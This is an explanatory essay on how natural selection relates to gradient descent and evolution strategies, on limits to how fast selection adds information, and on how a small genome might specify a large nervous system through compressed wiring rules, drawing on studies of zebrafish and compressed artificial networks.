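Now z is a list of traits, and Δz̄ lists the changes in their averages. P is a table of how much each trait varies and how strongly each pair of traits varies together, and P⁻¹ is its matrix inverse. G is the same kind of table for the part of the variation that offspring inherit. The selection gradient, β, lists the slope of relative fitness against each trait when the others stay the same.

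For a single trait, G divided by P is the heritability. In the junglefowl experiment, the heritability of fear was 0.17. If the birds chosen for breeding scored 10 points above their flock's average, Lande's equation would predict a rise of only 1.7 points in their offspring.

Selection on one trait can also change another if their inherited variation is correlated. Suppose flight distance has an inherited variance of 4, and its inherited covariance with alert distance, the distance at which an animal first looks up, is 2. If the slope of fitness is 0.1 for flight distance and zero for alert distance, flight distance rises by 0.4 metres and alert distance by 0.2 metres, even though alert distance doesn't affect fitness. Early digging in oldfield mice may be a side effect of this kind.

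A population also cannot move in a direction in which it does not vary, even if doing so would increase fitness. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, adds that strong selection uses up the variation it depends on, because the better variants replace the others. Progress then slows until mutation supplies new differences. Frank also relates β to the gradient in gradient descent. β is a slope fitted across all the individuals in a varied population, and it approaches the slope of fitness at a single point as the individuals become more alike.

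### Estimating a slope from random trials

Evolution strategies turn this principle into an algorithm. It keeps one list of numbers, x, such as the weights of a neural network. It adds random noise to x to make many altered copies, scores each copy, and moves x toward the changes that scored well.

Let F be the score, σ the size of the noise, and ε a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each trial scores x + σε. The version described by Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, climbs the average score of these altered copies:

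J(x) = E[F(x + σε)]

Its gradient has a simple form:

gradient of J(x) = E[F(x + σε) × ε] / σ

The formula multiplies each score by the noise that produced it, averages the products, and divides by the noise size. The derivation for a single parameter follows.

1. Call the tried value y, so that y = x + σε. The probability of trying y follows a bell curve p(y) centred on x, proportional to exp(−(y − x)²/2σ²).
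2. The average score is the sum, strictly the integral, of F(y) × p(y) over all values of y.
3. Moving x does not alter the score of any particular y. It alters only how often the algorithm tries that y. So the slope of the average is the sum of F(y) times the slope of p(y) with respect to x.
4. By ordinary calculus, the slope of p(y) is p(y) × (y − x)/σ². Since y − x = σε, this equals p(y) × ε/σ.
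5. The slope of the average score is therefore the average of F(y) × ε/σ.

With more parameters, the same steps apply to each one.

For example, suppose the score is −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3, and the search starts at x = 0 with σ = 0.5. Noise values of ε = +1 and ε = −1 give trials at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, which score −6.25 and −12.25. Multiplying each score by its ε gives −6.25 and +12.25, which average 3. Dividing by σ gives an estimated slope of 6, which equals the true slope, −2(x − 3), at x = 0. Moving x by a tenth of the estimate, to 0.6, raises the score from −9 to −5.76.

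The estimate is exact here because the noise was one unit each way. Random noise would give 6ε², which averages 6 but could be 1.5 or 24 for a particular pair. Salimans and colleagues also tried every change together with its opposite, which cancels some of the noise in the estimate. According to *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their program left out the division by two for each pair. This doubles every estimate, which has the same effect as a larger step.

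The estimate is the same kind of slope as Price's β. The covariance between the score and the tried values is σ times the average of F × ε, and the variance of the tried values is σ², so dividing the covariance by the variance gives the formula above. A breeder who let each altered copy reproduce in proportion to its score would shift the average along this slope without calculating it.

The derivation never uses the slope of F, so F doesn't need to have one. Suppose the score is 1 if x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. At x = 2.5, an infinitesimal change in x doesn't affect the score. But with σ = 0.5, about 16% of altered copies score 1, and at x = 2.6 about 21% do. The copies' average score therefore rises smoothly with x, even though the score itself jumps. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) gives this as a reason to use the method on systems that have no usable derivatives. Survival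 is also a score that jumps, since an animal either escapes or doesn't.

### Why the estimate is noisy

Each trial changes all the parameters at once and returns a single score. If the score rises, every change in that trial gets some of the credit, including the harmful ones. These errors average out over many trials, but they grow with the number of parameters.

If the score is locally linear, with the same slope in all *d* parameters, one pair of opposite trials estimates each parameter's slope with a typical error of √(*d* + 1) times the true slope. That is 1.4 times the slope for one parameter, 10 times for a hundred, and 1,000 times for a million. Averaging over *n* pairs divides the error by √*n*, so shrinking it to the size of the slope takes about as many pairs as there are parameters. An algorithm can take many small steps using inaccurate estimates and let the errors cancel, but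 it still needs many trials in total. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the parameters in one pass.

Salimans and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for general problems without smooth scores, the number of optimization steps needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They argue that in practice it depends on the difficulty of the problem, not the size of the network. Giving a network a second copy of every input doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder, because only the sum of each pair of weights affects the output. In their experiments, larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones. Similarly, a genome with more genes is not necessarily harder to improve if many of them have overlapping effects.

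Chance events in a long life add more noise. Imagine an animal that has 1,000 encounters and succeeds in each with a probability of one half. Its total successes vary by about 16 either way by luck. A mutation that guarantees success in one kind of encounter, which happens ten times, adds only five to the total on average. Detecting that difference at twice its standard error would require comparing about 80 lives with the mutation and 80 without it. A learner that noticed the result of each encounter could detect the change within a single life, since ten successes in a row happen by luck only once in 1,024 tries.

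Selection depends on how well each genome does overall, so it can work without identifying which actions helped. Salimans and colleagues show that this can be an advantage. Many reinforcement learning methods add randomness to each action and then estimate which of the random choices mattered. If they use only the total reward, the noise in that estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. An evolution strategy makes its random choices once, at the start of each trial, so additional actions don't add noise in this way. Reinforcement learning methods can reduce the noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, but this makes their estimates less accurate for actions with long-lasting effects.

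### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

An even simpler procedure also follows the gradient on average. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues considered a single network rather than a population. At each step, a computer makes a small random change to every weight. It keeps the change if the error does not rise and otherwise restores the old weights.

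Near any point, half of all small changes lower the error and half raise it. Selection discards the harmful half, and the changes that remain all point at least partly downhill. Their sideways components are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel and the average step points straight downhill. For mutations of size σ, and counting discarded changes as steps of zero, the average step has length σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is. This corresponds to gradient descent with a fixed step length.

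Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a less strict rule, which keeps a change that raises the error by ΔU with probability exp(−*b* ΔU). A larger *b* makes the rule stricter. For small mutations, the average path matches ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of *b*σ²/2, and a single run follows this path with random noise added.

The researchers tested the first rule by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. One network had 90 parameters and another had 7,489, in eight hidden layers. Individual runs deviated to either side of the gradient descent path, but the average of 1,000 runs of the small network, or 100 of the large one, stayed close to it. In one comparison, ten mutation steps corresponded to one very small step of gradient descent.

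The match is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero. Larger mutations can still improve a network, but by a different path, and very large ones prevent progress. The proof also doesn't cover populations whose members interact, or mutations that add or remove connections. Real populations exchange genes by mating, and their mutations can have large effects, so the proof shows that mutation and selection can amount to gradient descent, but not that natural selection usually does.

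### Designs that tolerate disturbance

An evolution strategy increases the average score of many randomly altered copies of a design, and the design with the best average may not be the one that scores highest unaltered. Suppose one design scores 10 if its parameter is within 0.1 of its ideal value, another scores 6 if its parameter is within 1 of its own ideal value, and both score 0 otherwise. If copies are made by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each ideal value, copies of the first design average 1.6 and copies of the second average 5.7. The algorithm therefore favours the second design, although the first scores higher when unaltered.

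In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether this happens in a large network. They trained controllers with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using three methods: an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm that kept the best 5% of a population and mutated them, and a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients without altering the weights at random. For each method, they took ten controllers that walked about equally well, made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each, and compared the copies' median score with the original's.

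When the researchers altered the controllers, those from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The genetic algorithm's controllers were the least robust, even when the researchers altered them only by the much smaller amounts that algorithm had used in training. Mutation and selection therefore do not guarantee robustness. Lehman and colleagues explain that ordinary evolutionary algorithms tend to favour robustness only indirectly, for instance when mutation rates are high and the best designs do not pass unchanged into the next generation.

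These disturbances were changes to the weights, so they resemble mutations more than changes in the environment. The experiment did not show whether the same controllers would also cope better with a slippery floor. There is a separate, simpler reason to expect selection to favour designs that cope with varied conditions. If one design scores 10 in calm air and 0 in wind, and another scores 7 in both, a single calm trial favours the first. But over many trials, half of them windy, the first averages 5 and the second 7.

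### How fast selection can add information

Noise limits how accurately selection can shape a genome, and biologists have tried to measure this limit in bits. Each DNA position can hold any of four letters, so specifying the letter takes two bits. If selection determined the letters at 100 positions that would otherwise be random, it would have added 200 bits of information to the genome.

Motoo Kimura in 1961 and R. P. Worden in 1995 concluded that the rate cannot exceed the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines this cost as C = E(w log₂ w), where w is again relative fitness. In the invented flock, half the animals had a relative fitness of 2 and half had 0, so C was ½ × 2 × log₂ 2, or one bit. Under Kimura's and Worden's bounds, the flock could gain at most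 one bit per generation.

Those bounds came from calculations that ignored chance. Hledík and colleagues allowed for it and proved a much looser limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is the number of parents selected for each offspring, which is one without mating and up to two with it. The ten animals of the flock reproduced without mating, so they could gain up to ten bits. But selection approaches this limit only when it acts weakly on each gene. When selection is strong, much of its cost comes from making a useful gene spread faster, which adds no information if the gene would have spread anyway. In the extreme case where only carriers of one new gene can breed, the gain falls to one bit per unit of cost.

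Weak effects across many genes can add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes that each slightly affected the same trait. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit of information in each gene, but about 88 bits in the trait as a whole.

Mating helps because it can bring together useful mutations that arose in different individuals. Without it, the lineages that carry them compete, and all but one eventually disappear. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, David MacKay showed that selection gains information faster with this mixing of genes than under asexual reproduction.

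The two bounds differ greatly for a species like humans. With an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents per offspring and a modest cost of 0.03 bits, the new bound is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that would be 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. The early bound would allow only 30,000 bits in the same time. Hledík and colleagues doubt that evolution ever came near the higher figure, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. Their result removes an argument that evolution must have been too slow, but it doesn't establish how fast evolution was.

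### Which behaviours can evolve in a reasonable time

A limit in bits takes no account of how hard a particular behaviour is to find. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant addressed this in 2009 with a theory of evolvability. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) sets out its main parts:

- An organism's behaviour is a function that maps each situation to one of two responses, +1 or −1, such as fleeing or staying.
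- The representation is the set of functions that the organism's genome can express.
- Mutation is a random procedure that turns one of these functions into a nearby one.
- The ideal function gives the best response in every situation.
- Performance is the average agreement with the ideal, from −1 for always wrong to +1 for always right.

A class of ideal functions is evolvable if some combination of representation and mutation can get close to any function in the class without the population or the number of generations growing exponentially with the size of the problem.

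The main result is that a class is evolvable exactly when a learner could master it using only correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner proposes a function and receives an estimate of how well it agrees with the ideal on average. The learner never sees an individual situation with its correct response. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) explains that learning from such estimates is weaker than learning from individual examples. The restriction suits evolution because selection acts on how well an animal does over its whole life.

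Selection therefore cannot guide evolution towards some simple rules. Suppose an animal should flee if it sees a shadow or hears a rustle, but not if it does both or neither, and all four situations are equally common. A mutant that flees from every shadow, or from every rustle, uses half of the right information but is right only half the time, which is no better than chance. Now suppose there are 20 cues and the right response depends on whether an odd number of certain cues is present. There are about a million such rules, and every wrong one agrees with the right one exactly half the time. A learner could find the rule by algebra after seeing a few dozen individual cases, but evolution could find it only by chance.

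With only two cues, a lucky mutation might well do this, so the theory rules out such behaviour only as the number of cues grows. It also favours evolution by allowing any representation and mutation procedure that works, including ones unlike any real genetic system. Valiant's basic model allows performance to fall along the way. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) made the theory somewhat more realistic by proving that many classes can evolve without such falls. The proof applies when the frequencies of the different situations are fixed in advance, but it does not extend in general to evolution that must work whatever those frequencies are.

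### Plateaus and deceptive landscapes

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each point is a possible genome and its height is that genome's fitness. The rule with 20 cues gives an almost perfectly flat landscape with one sharp peak. On the flat part, all the nearby variants score the same, so selection cannot favour any of them. The evolution-strategy estimate there averages zero, because it multiplies a constant score by noise that averages zero. This kind of problem may explain the score of zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* in Salimans and colleagues' tests on video games, since a player of that game has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

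In a deceptive landscape, the slopes lead away from the best design. Suppose the invented animals are camouflaged. Those that stay still until a predator is 2 metres away leave 1.5 young on average. Those that flee at 10 metres leave only 0.8, because they give away their position too late to escape, and those that flee at 30 metres leave 2. If the whole flock flees at about 2 metres, animals that flee slightly earlier do worse, and selection removes them. Darwin's account of the honeycomb does not have this problem, because every small step towards a regular comb saved some wax.

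A population that varies widely can sometimes get past such obstacles. Lehman and colleagues compared evolution strategies with gradient-following on simple artificial landscapes, including one with a strip of zero fitness between a slope and higher ground. When the random changes to each copy were large, some copies landed beyond the strip and scored well, and the rest of the population followed. When the changes were small, the search stopped at the edge, as gradient-following did. When the researchers removed the higher ground, the search with large changes stayed where it was. A gradient-follower with momentum, which keeps moving in its previous direction, crossed the strip when there was higher ground beyond it, but also ran off into the zero-fitness region when there was none.

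Wide variation is a disadvantage on other landscapes. Where fitness rose along a narrowing path, the wide search stopped partway because too many copies fell off the sides, while gradient-following reached the end. On a hill with a small hole at the top, the wide search settled with its centre in the hole, where fitness was zero, because most copies landed on the high ground around it.

Populations can also leave a local peak by chance, particularly if they are small, or because a change in the environment reshapes the fitness landscape. Learning can help them leave a plateau too, as a later section describes.

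### In what sense evolution is gradient-free

Engineers call evolutionary algorithms gradient-free because they need only a score for each candidate solution. Natural selection is gradient-free in the same sense. It works without a formula for fitness, and even when fitness jumps from one value to another, as it does between an animal that escapes a predator and one that is caught.

But when better variants leave more offspring, the average trait does move according to the slope of fitness across the population. Frank describes this as an implicit calculation. The slope exists only as a pattern in who reproduces, but if mutations are small and the population varies little, it is close to the gradient a computer would find by calculus.

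The movement still differs from plain gradient descent, which multiplies every slope by the same step size. Selection multiplies the slopes by the inherited variances and covariances in G, so a population may move quickly along a gentle slope if it varies a lot in that direction, and it may not move at all along a steep slope if it doesn't vary in that direction. Variation also determines how far the population can reach. On the landscape with the strip of zero fitness, the slope at the edge contained no information about the higher ground, and the search found it only because some altered copies were already there.

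## How a small genome can specify a large nervous system

Selection can change a nervous system only by changing the genome that builds it. In animals with large brains, the genome is far too short to list every connection between neurons. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and builds an argument about innate behaviour on it:

1. Many animals behave competently too soon after birth for learning to explain it.
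2. They must therefore inherit this competence, in the form of wiring that the genome specifies.
3. In a large brain, the genome cannot specify the wiring connection by connection.
4. The genome must therefore hold a compressed description, a set of rules from which the embryo builds the brain.

Zador also suggests, more speculatively, that the compression is useful. A short description has no room for incidental detail, so the rules that fit may work in many situations.

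### The arithmetic for a worm and a human

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, the connections between them. If the synapses are listed by sending neuron, each entry has to name only the receiving neuron. One bit, a yes or a no, halves the number of candidates, so naming one neuron out of 302 takes log₂ 302, or about 8.2 bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the worm's genome at about 10⁸ DNA letters, which can hold two bits each.

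| | *C. elegans* | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 10¹¹ |
| Synapses | 7,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Bits to name one target | 8.2 | 37 |
| Bits for the whole list | 5.8 × 10⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Letters in the genome | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Bits the genome can hold | 2 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁹ |
| List divided by genome | 0.0003 | 620,000 |

Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, as one would expect if their genes determined it. The worm's genome could hold a list of its neural connections about 3,500 times over, but that capacity is not evidence that the genome contains such a list.

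A list of the targets of every synapse in the human brain would be about 620,000 times too long to fit in the human genome. Zador puts the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly too high on these figures. Even if the entire genome were used for the list, it could specify the targets of only 160 million of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

Different assumptions change the ratio, but the full list of connections still would not fit in the genome. The order in which a neuron's thousand targets are listed doesn't matter, so an efficient code would need about 28 bits per synapse instead of 37. If each neuron could connect only to its 10,000 nearest neighbours, about 5 bits would be enough, but the list would still be nearly 80,000 times too long. Limiting connections to neighbours is also already a wiring rule.

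### Zebrafish raised without nerve impulses

Zador argues mainly from examples that animals are competent early in life. Besides colts and spiders, he mentions squirrels, which jump from tree to tree within months of birth. These examples show that some behaviour appears early, but they cannot establish his broader claim that most animal behaviour is innate.

An animal that is competent at birth may also have practised before it was born, as mallard ducklings do inside the egg. A developing brain might train itself in a similar way. Neurons fire spontaneously before they receive any visual input, and many neuroscientists think this activity tunes the brain's wiring.

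Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, tested this idea in zebrafish. A six-day-old zebrafish turns to follow a moving pattern, a response that holds it in place in a stream. Fish raised in complete darkness turned the correct way 94.9% of the time, compared with 96.7% for fish raised normally, and they did almost as well on their first trial.

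The researchers then kept other fish in a drug that blocks nerve impulses, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day. Spontaneous activity normally begins during this period. In the first hour after the fish left the drug, only 55% of their turns were correct. The figure rose to 75% after two hours in clean water, 89% after six hours and 93% after a day, compared with 96% in normal fish.

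This improvement could mean that the drug was wearing off or that the fish were learning very quickly. The fish recovered in the dark, where they had little to learn from. The researchers also recorded from neurons in three fish as the drug washed out. If the fish had been learning, the neurons should have responded to any movement at first and only later become selective for leftward or rightward movement. Instead, they were selective for one direction as soon as they began responding. The same happened in normally raised fish that had spent only an hour in the drug.

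The treated fish swam less than half as often as other fish, and some had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders. The drug also left some signalling between neurons intact, including the spontaneous release of chemical transmitters. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that this behaviour needs neither visual experience nor nerve impulses to develop.

The evidence from mammals is more mixed. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that closing one eye of a young animal seriously disrupts its visual cortex, which suggests that experience wires the cortex. But when they closed both eyes, the cortex remained surprisingly normal. The zebrafish researchers argue that much of the damage in such experiments comes from competition, in which active inputs take over the territory of silent ones.

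### Rules, chance and learning

The genome has too few bits to list every connection in the brain. This is compatible with behaviour being innate, but also with the opposite view, that the genome supplies a rough sketch and learning fills in the detail. The shortage of bits supports Zador's conclusion only when combined with early competence, because only the wiring that works before an animal has learned anything must come from a short description.

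Chance can also supply detail in the wiring. Each Kenyon cell in an insect's brain combines signals from several neurons that carry information about smells. According to *Spatial constraints and cell surface molecule depletion*, partly random wiring could produce these combinations with very little genetic information, though biologists still debate how random the wiring is. The cells connect to inputs that lie close together, even when those inputs have different molecules.

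The figure of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits is therefore the length of a full list of connections, not the amount of information that evolution had to supply. If many connections could differ without affecting behaviour, the genome would not have to specify them.

### Indirect encoding

A direct encoding lists a network's connections one by one, while an indirect encoding specifies rules for growing the network. In Zador's simplest example of an indirect encoding, the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours specifies a grid of any size.

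Real neurons carry molecules on their surfaces that help growing nerve fibres find their partners. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, represent this kind of matching with a formula:

W = X O Xᵀ

- X lists how strongly each neuron expresses each gene.
- O lists how much each pair of genes promotes or hinders a connection.
- W is the resulting table of connection weights, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

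Suppose a sending neuron expresses gene A at level 1 and gene B at level 0.5, while the receiving neuron expresses only gene C, at level 1. If the pair A and C contributes 2 and the pair B and C contributes −1, the connection's weight is 1 × 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) × 1 = 1.5. For 1,000 neurons and ten genes, X (the expression levels) and O (the contributions of gene pairs) together contain 10,100 numbers, while encoding every possible connection directly would take a million. Researchers used an earlier model of this kind to infer rules for one class of connections in *C. elegans*, so an animal may use rules even when its genome has room to list its connections.

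A mutation in a direct encoding alters one connection, but in an indirect encoding, a change to one entry of O alters every connection between neurons that express the two genes that entry relates. Selection can therefore rewire a large brain in a few steps, though it can't easily adjust one connection without disturbing others.

A genome of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible states, so the rules it encodes can produce at most 2ᵇ different networks, which excludes most large networks. Zador's argument holds only if some of the networks a genome can specify are good at useful tasks.

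### Generating a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether such networks exist. They used a small artificial network as the genome and had it generate the weights of a much larger one, which performed the task. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits, loosely representing the molecules on its surface. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

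The main version of the procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a large network whose weights are random.
2. Train it briefly on the task by gradient descent.
3. Train the small network, also by gradient descent, to reproduce the large network's new weights from the neurons' labels.
4. Discard the large network's weights and replace them with those that the small network generates.
5. Return to step 2. After 500 rounds, test the large network with freshly generated weights and no further training.

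The first task was to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The large network had 636,010 parameters. It scored 10% with random weights, no better than guessing, and about 98% after ordinary training. With weights generated by a small network of 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, it scored 94% without training. With weights generated by a network of 613 parameters, 1,038 times fewer, it scored 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so accuracy depended on their arrangement, not just their range.

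These ratios don't count the information needed to produce the labels. Each pixel's label gives its row and column, so the small network is supplied with the layout of the image. A real embryo needs some process to give its cells their molecular markers, and the genome has to specify that process too.

CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, needed a deeper network with about 1.4 million parameters. At 92-fold compression, the untrained network scored 76%, compared with 89% for the fully trained one.

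Compression gave the network a better start but did not make it learn faster. When the researchers trained a compressed network further on the photographs, it improved from 76% at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached 76% by training. A genome that provides innate ability therefore does not automatically provide readiness to learn, or vice versa.

### New tasks, video games and a simulated cheetah

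If compression keeps only what is generally useful, a compressed network should also have an advantage on related tasks. In the first test of this, however, weights compressed from the digit task gave no advantage in recognising pictures of clothing, and the network learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspected that the digits were too simple to teach the network anything general about images.

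Transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. Starting with all the weights trained on photographs reduced the training time from about 20 passes through the data to one. The compressed weights did just as well with 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the uncompressed version after 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, probably because the early layers detect features that many images share, while the last layers are specific to the original categories.

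The researchers also compressed networks trained by reinforcement learning. On the video game *BeamRider*, a network with 3.3 million parameters was compressed about 3,500-fold and still played nearly as well from its first game as it had after training. However, training had only doubled the uncompressed network's score, so the result is less impressive than the compression ratio makes it seem. The results for *Space Invaders* were similar.

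The last task was to make a simulated cheetah run. Uncompressed networks often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks compressed 4.9-fold ran normally from the start. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much sooner. This is the best evidence in the study that compression discourages odd solutions that work only in one setting, though it comes from a small network of 6,092 parameters and a handful of training runs.

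These ratios are well below the 620,000 calculated for humans. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could go further, because the minimum size of the small network depends on the length of the labels. Labels for 1,000 neurons need 10 binary digits, and labels for 10¹¹ neurons need only 37. The method could therefore label every neuron in a human brain, but that doesn't guarantee the resulting brain would do anything useful. Deleting weak connections would help much less. Engineers can often remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but this shortens the list only about tenfold.

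### Compression without selection

Shuvaev and colleagues trained both the large network and the small one by gradient descent instead of selection, because it is faster. They also trained each new genome to copy weights that the large network had just learned, which animals cannot do. They acknowledge that this step is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic, though they think its overall effect is similar to that of Darwinian evolution.

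The experiment shows that a short description can specify a competent network for these tasks, but it does not test whether mutation and selection could find that description. Selection would have to search using only a score for each whole network, and a mutation in the small network would change many weights at once.

Barabási and colleagues removed one of the unrealistic steps. In their model, the computer generates the weights from the gene rules, measures the error on a batch of images and uses backpropagation to adjust the rules. It then discards the weights and generates new ones from the adjusted rules. Learned weights never pass into the genome, but the rules still improve by gradient descent.

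The basic version of the model compressed very little. To match the 93% accuracy of a simple digit classifier, it needed nine genes per neuron and 90% as many parameters as the classifier. A spatial version compressed far more. It arranges the neurons in a grid and lets each gene's activity fade with distance from a centre, as the concentration of many molecules does in an embryo. Three numbers then describe a gene's activity across a layer of any size. For a two-layer network of about 620,000 weights, this version reached over 80% accuracy at roughly 4,000-fold compression.

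That figure may not depend on the rules being biologically realistic. The researchers also tried multiplying a fixed table of random numbers by a small trained table, a standard way to find out how few adjustable numbers a task needs. On the two-layer network, this did about as well as the spatial gene rules. Much of the compression is therefore possible because recognising digits is easy, and the result gives little indication of how well the same rules would encode a harder skill.

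Barabási and colleagues also adjusted the rules to make learning faster. Their networks were trained for two steps on one example of each of five unfamiliar written characters, then tested on new examples. An ordinary network reached 89.5% accuracy, a compressed network with a tenth of the parameters reached 90.5%, and one with a thousandth reached 83.2%. Ordinary networks also got worse if the outer training, which adjusts a network to learn faster, went on too long, but the compressed ones did not. Barabási and colleagues optimised performance after learning, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues had optimised performance before it, which probably helps explain why the networks in the Shuvaev study started out better but did not learn faster.

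### Wiring that works without trained weights

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, used an evolutionary algorithm to test how much of a skill a network's wiring alone can hold. They gave every connection in a network the same weight. The algorithm starts with a population of very sparse networks. It tests each one without any learning, using six different shared weights from −2 to 2, and ranks the networks mainly by average score and number of connections, favouring fewer connections. It then makes altered copies of the best networks, with an additional unit, an additional connection or a different function in one unit.

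The table gives average scores for the best evolved wiring on three simulated control tasks. Higher scores are better, but they can't be compared between tasks.

| Task | Random shared weight | Best shared weight | Separate random weights | Separate trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | 515 | 723 | 57 | 932 |
| Walk on two legs | 51 | 261 | −46 | 332 |
| Drive a racing car | 375 | 608 | −69 | 893 |

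Conventional networks scored only 8, −35 and −37 with their best shared weight, although they did about as well as the evolved ones after full training. The evolved wiring therefore contains much of the skill. In the pole task, for example, some connections push the cart back towards the centre, and the direction of the push matters more than its strength.

This also explains why the networks fail when each connection gets its own random weight, since about half of the weights then have the wrong sign. Gaier and Ha first tried to evolve networks that would work with separate random weights. They seemed to have succeeded at one point, but then found that a bug had given all the connections the same random value. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a way to find good subnetworks among connections with separate random weights. But each subnetwork suits one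 particular set of random weights, so an animal would have to inherit those weights as well as the wiring.

Gaier and Ha also evolved a network that recognises digits, which allows a rough comparison with the compressed networks.

| Study | What the network inherits | Accuracy without training | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvaev and colleagues | 1,973 numbers | 94% | Gradient descent |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | 613 numbers | 79% | Gradient descent |
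| Barabási and colleagues | About 160 numbers | Over 80% | Gradient descent |
| Gaier and Ha | 1,849 listed connections and one shared weight | 82% with a random weight, 92% with the best | Evolutionary algorithm |

The comparison is only rough because Gaier and Ha used smaller images and straightened the digits first. The evolved network also does not solve the genomic bottleneck, because its genome lists every connection, which is practical for 1,849 connections but not for 100 trillion. The study shows that selection can build innate skill into wiring, and the compression studies show that short rules can specify skilled networks, but neither kind of study tests both claims together.

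### Selection acting on wiring rules

*Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which each neuron belongs to a type. For each pair of types, the genome specifies the average weight of their connections and how much the weights vary. Development then draws each weight at random from that distribution, so the same genome produces a different brain each time.

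On digits and photographs, this random version did worse than the method of Shuvaev and colleagues at low compression and better at high compression. When the task was to make a simulated four-legged animal walk, performance fell gradually as the researchers reduced the number of cell types, then dropped steeply at about 16, so wiring rules can apparently be too coarse for a skill. Lachi and colleagues also used gradient descent, but they adapted an earlier model that used an evolution strategy, which searches using only performance scores. In that model, the networks had more than 100,000 possible connections, but 635 inherited numbers, mostly connection probabilities between types of neuron, were enough to make a simulated four-legged animal walk without training. This kind of search can therefore find compressed wiring rules for at least one fairly complicated movement.

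Other researchers have continued to use gradients. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) studied a network of repeated modules. One of its tasks was to report whether the last few digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Each time the network mastered one length, the researchers added a copy of the module and required the network to handle sequences one digit longer. A small network generated the connections between successive modules.

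Each new link between modules of 80 neurons has 6,400 weights. If these are trained directly, the number of trained parameters grows with every module added. If the small network generates them, the number stays nearly constant, because the same few parameters produce every link. The generated links also resembled one another closely, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for links trained directly. When the modules were small, networks with generated links were more robust to random changes in their weights.

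An embryo could use the same kind of repetition, since one set of rules can build many similar circuits. But the study provides little evidence about whether selection could find those rules. Its task, like the earlier example with 20 cues, is an odd-or-even task, and selection cannot approach the solution gradually. Hamidi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by lengthening the task one digit at a time and using backpropagation. They leave evolutionary search to future work.

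### Whether the bottleneck is an advantage

The evidence for Zador's suggestion that compression is beneficial is mixed. The cheetah and the modular network support it, but the clothing test does not. A bottleneck can help an agent generalise, but it can also make a good design harder to find, as Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) report in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*. Their agents inherited rules for changing connections during life. The researchers limited the number of rules, so that many connections had to share one, and expected the agents to cope better with changed environments. Instead, the agents performed poorly because finding the rules and assigning them to connections at the same time was so difficult. Other researchers had more success by starting with many rules and merging similar ones, though *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked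 Meta-Learning* (2021) criticises this method as requiring a lot of computation and being hard to scale up.

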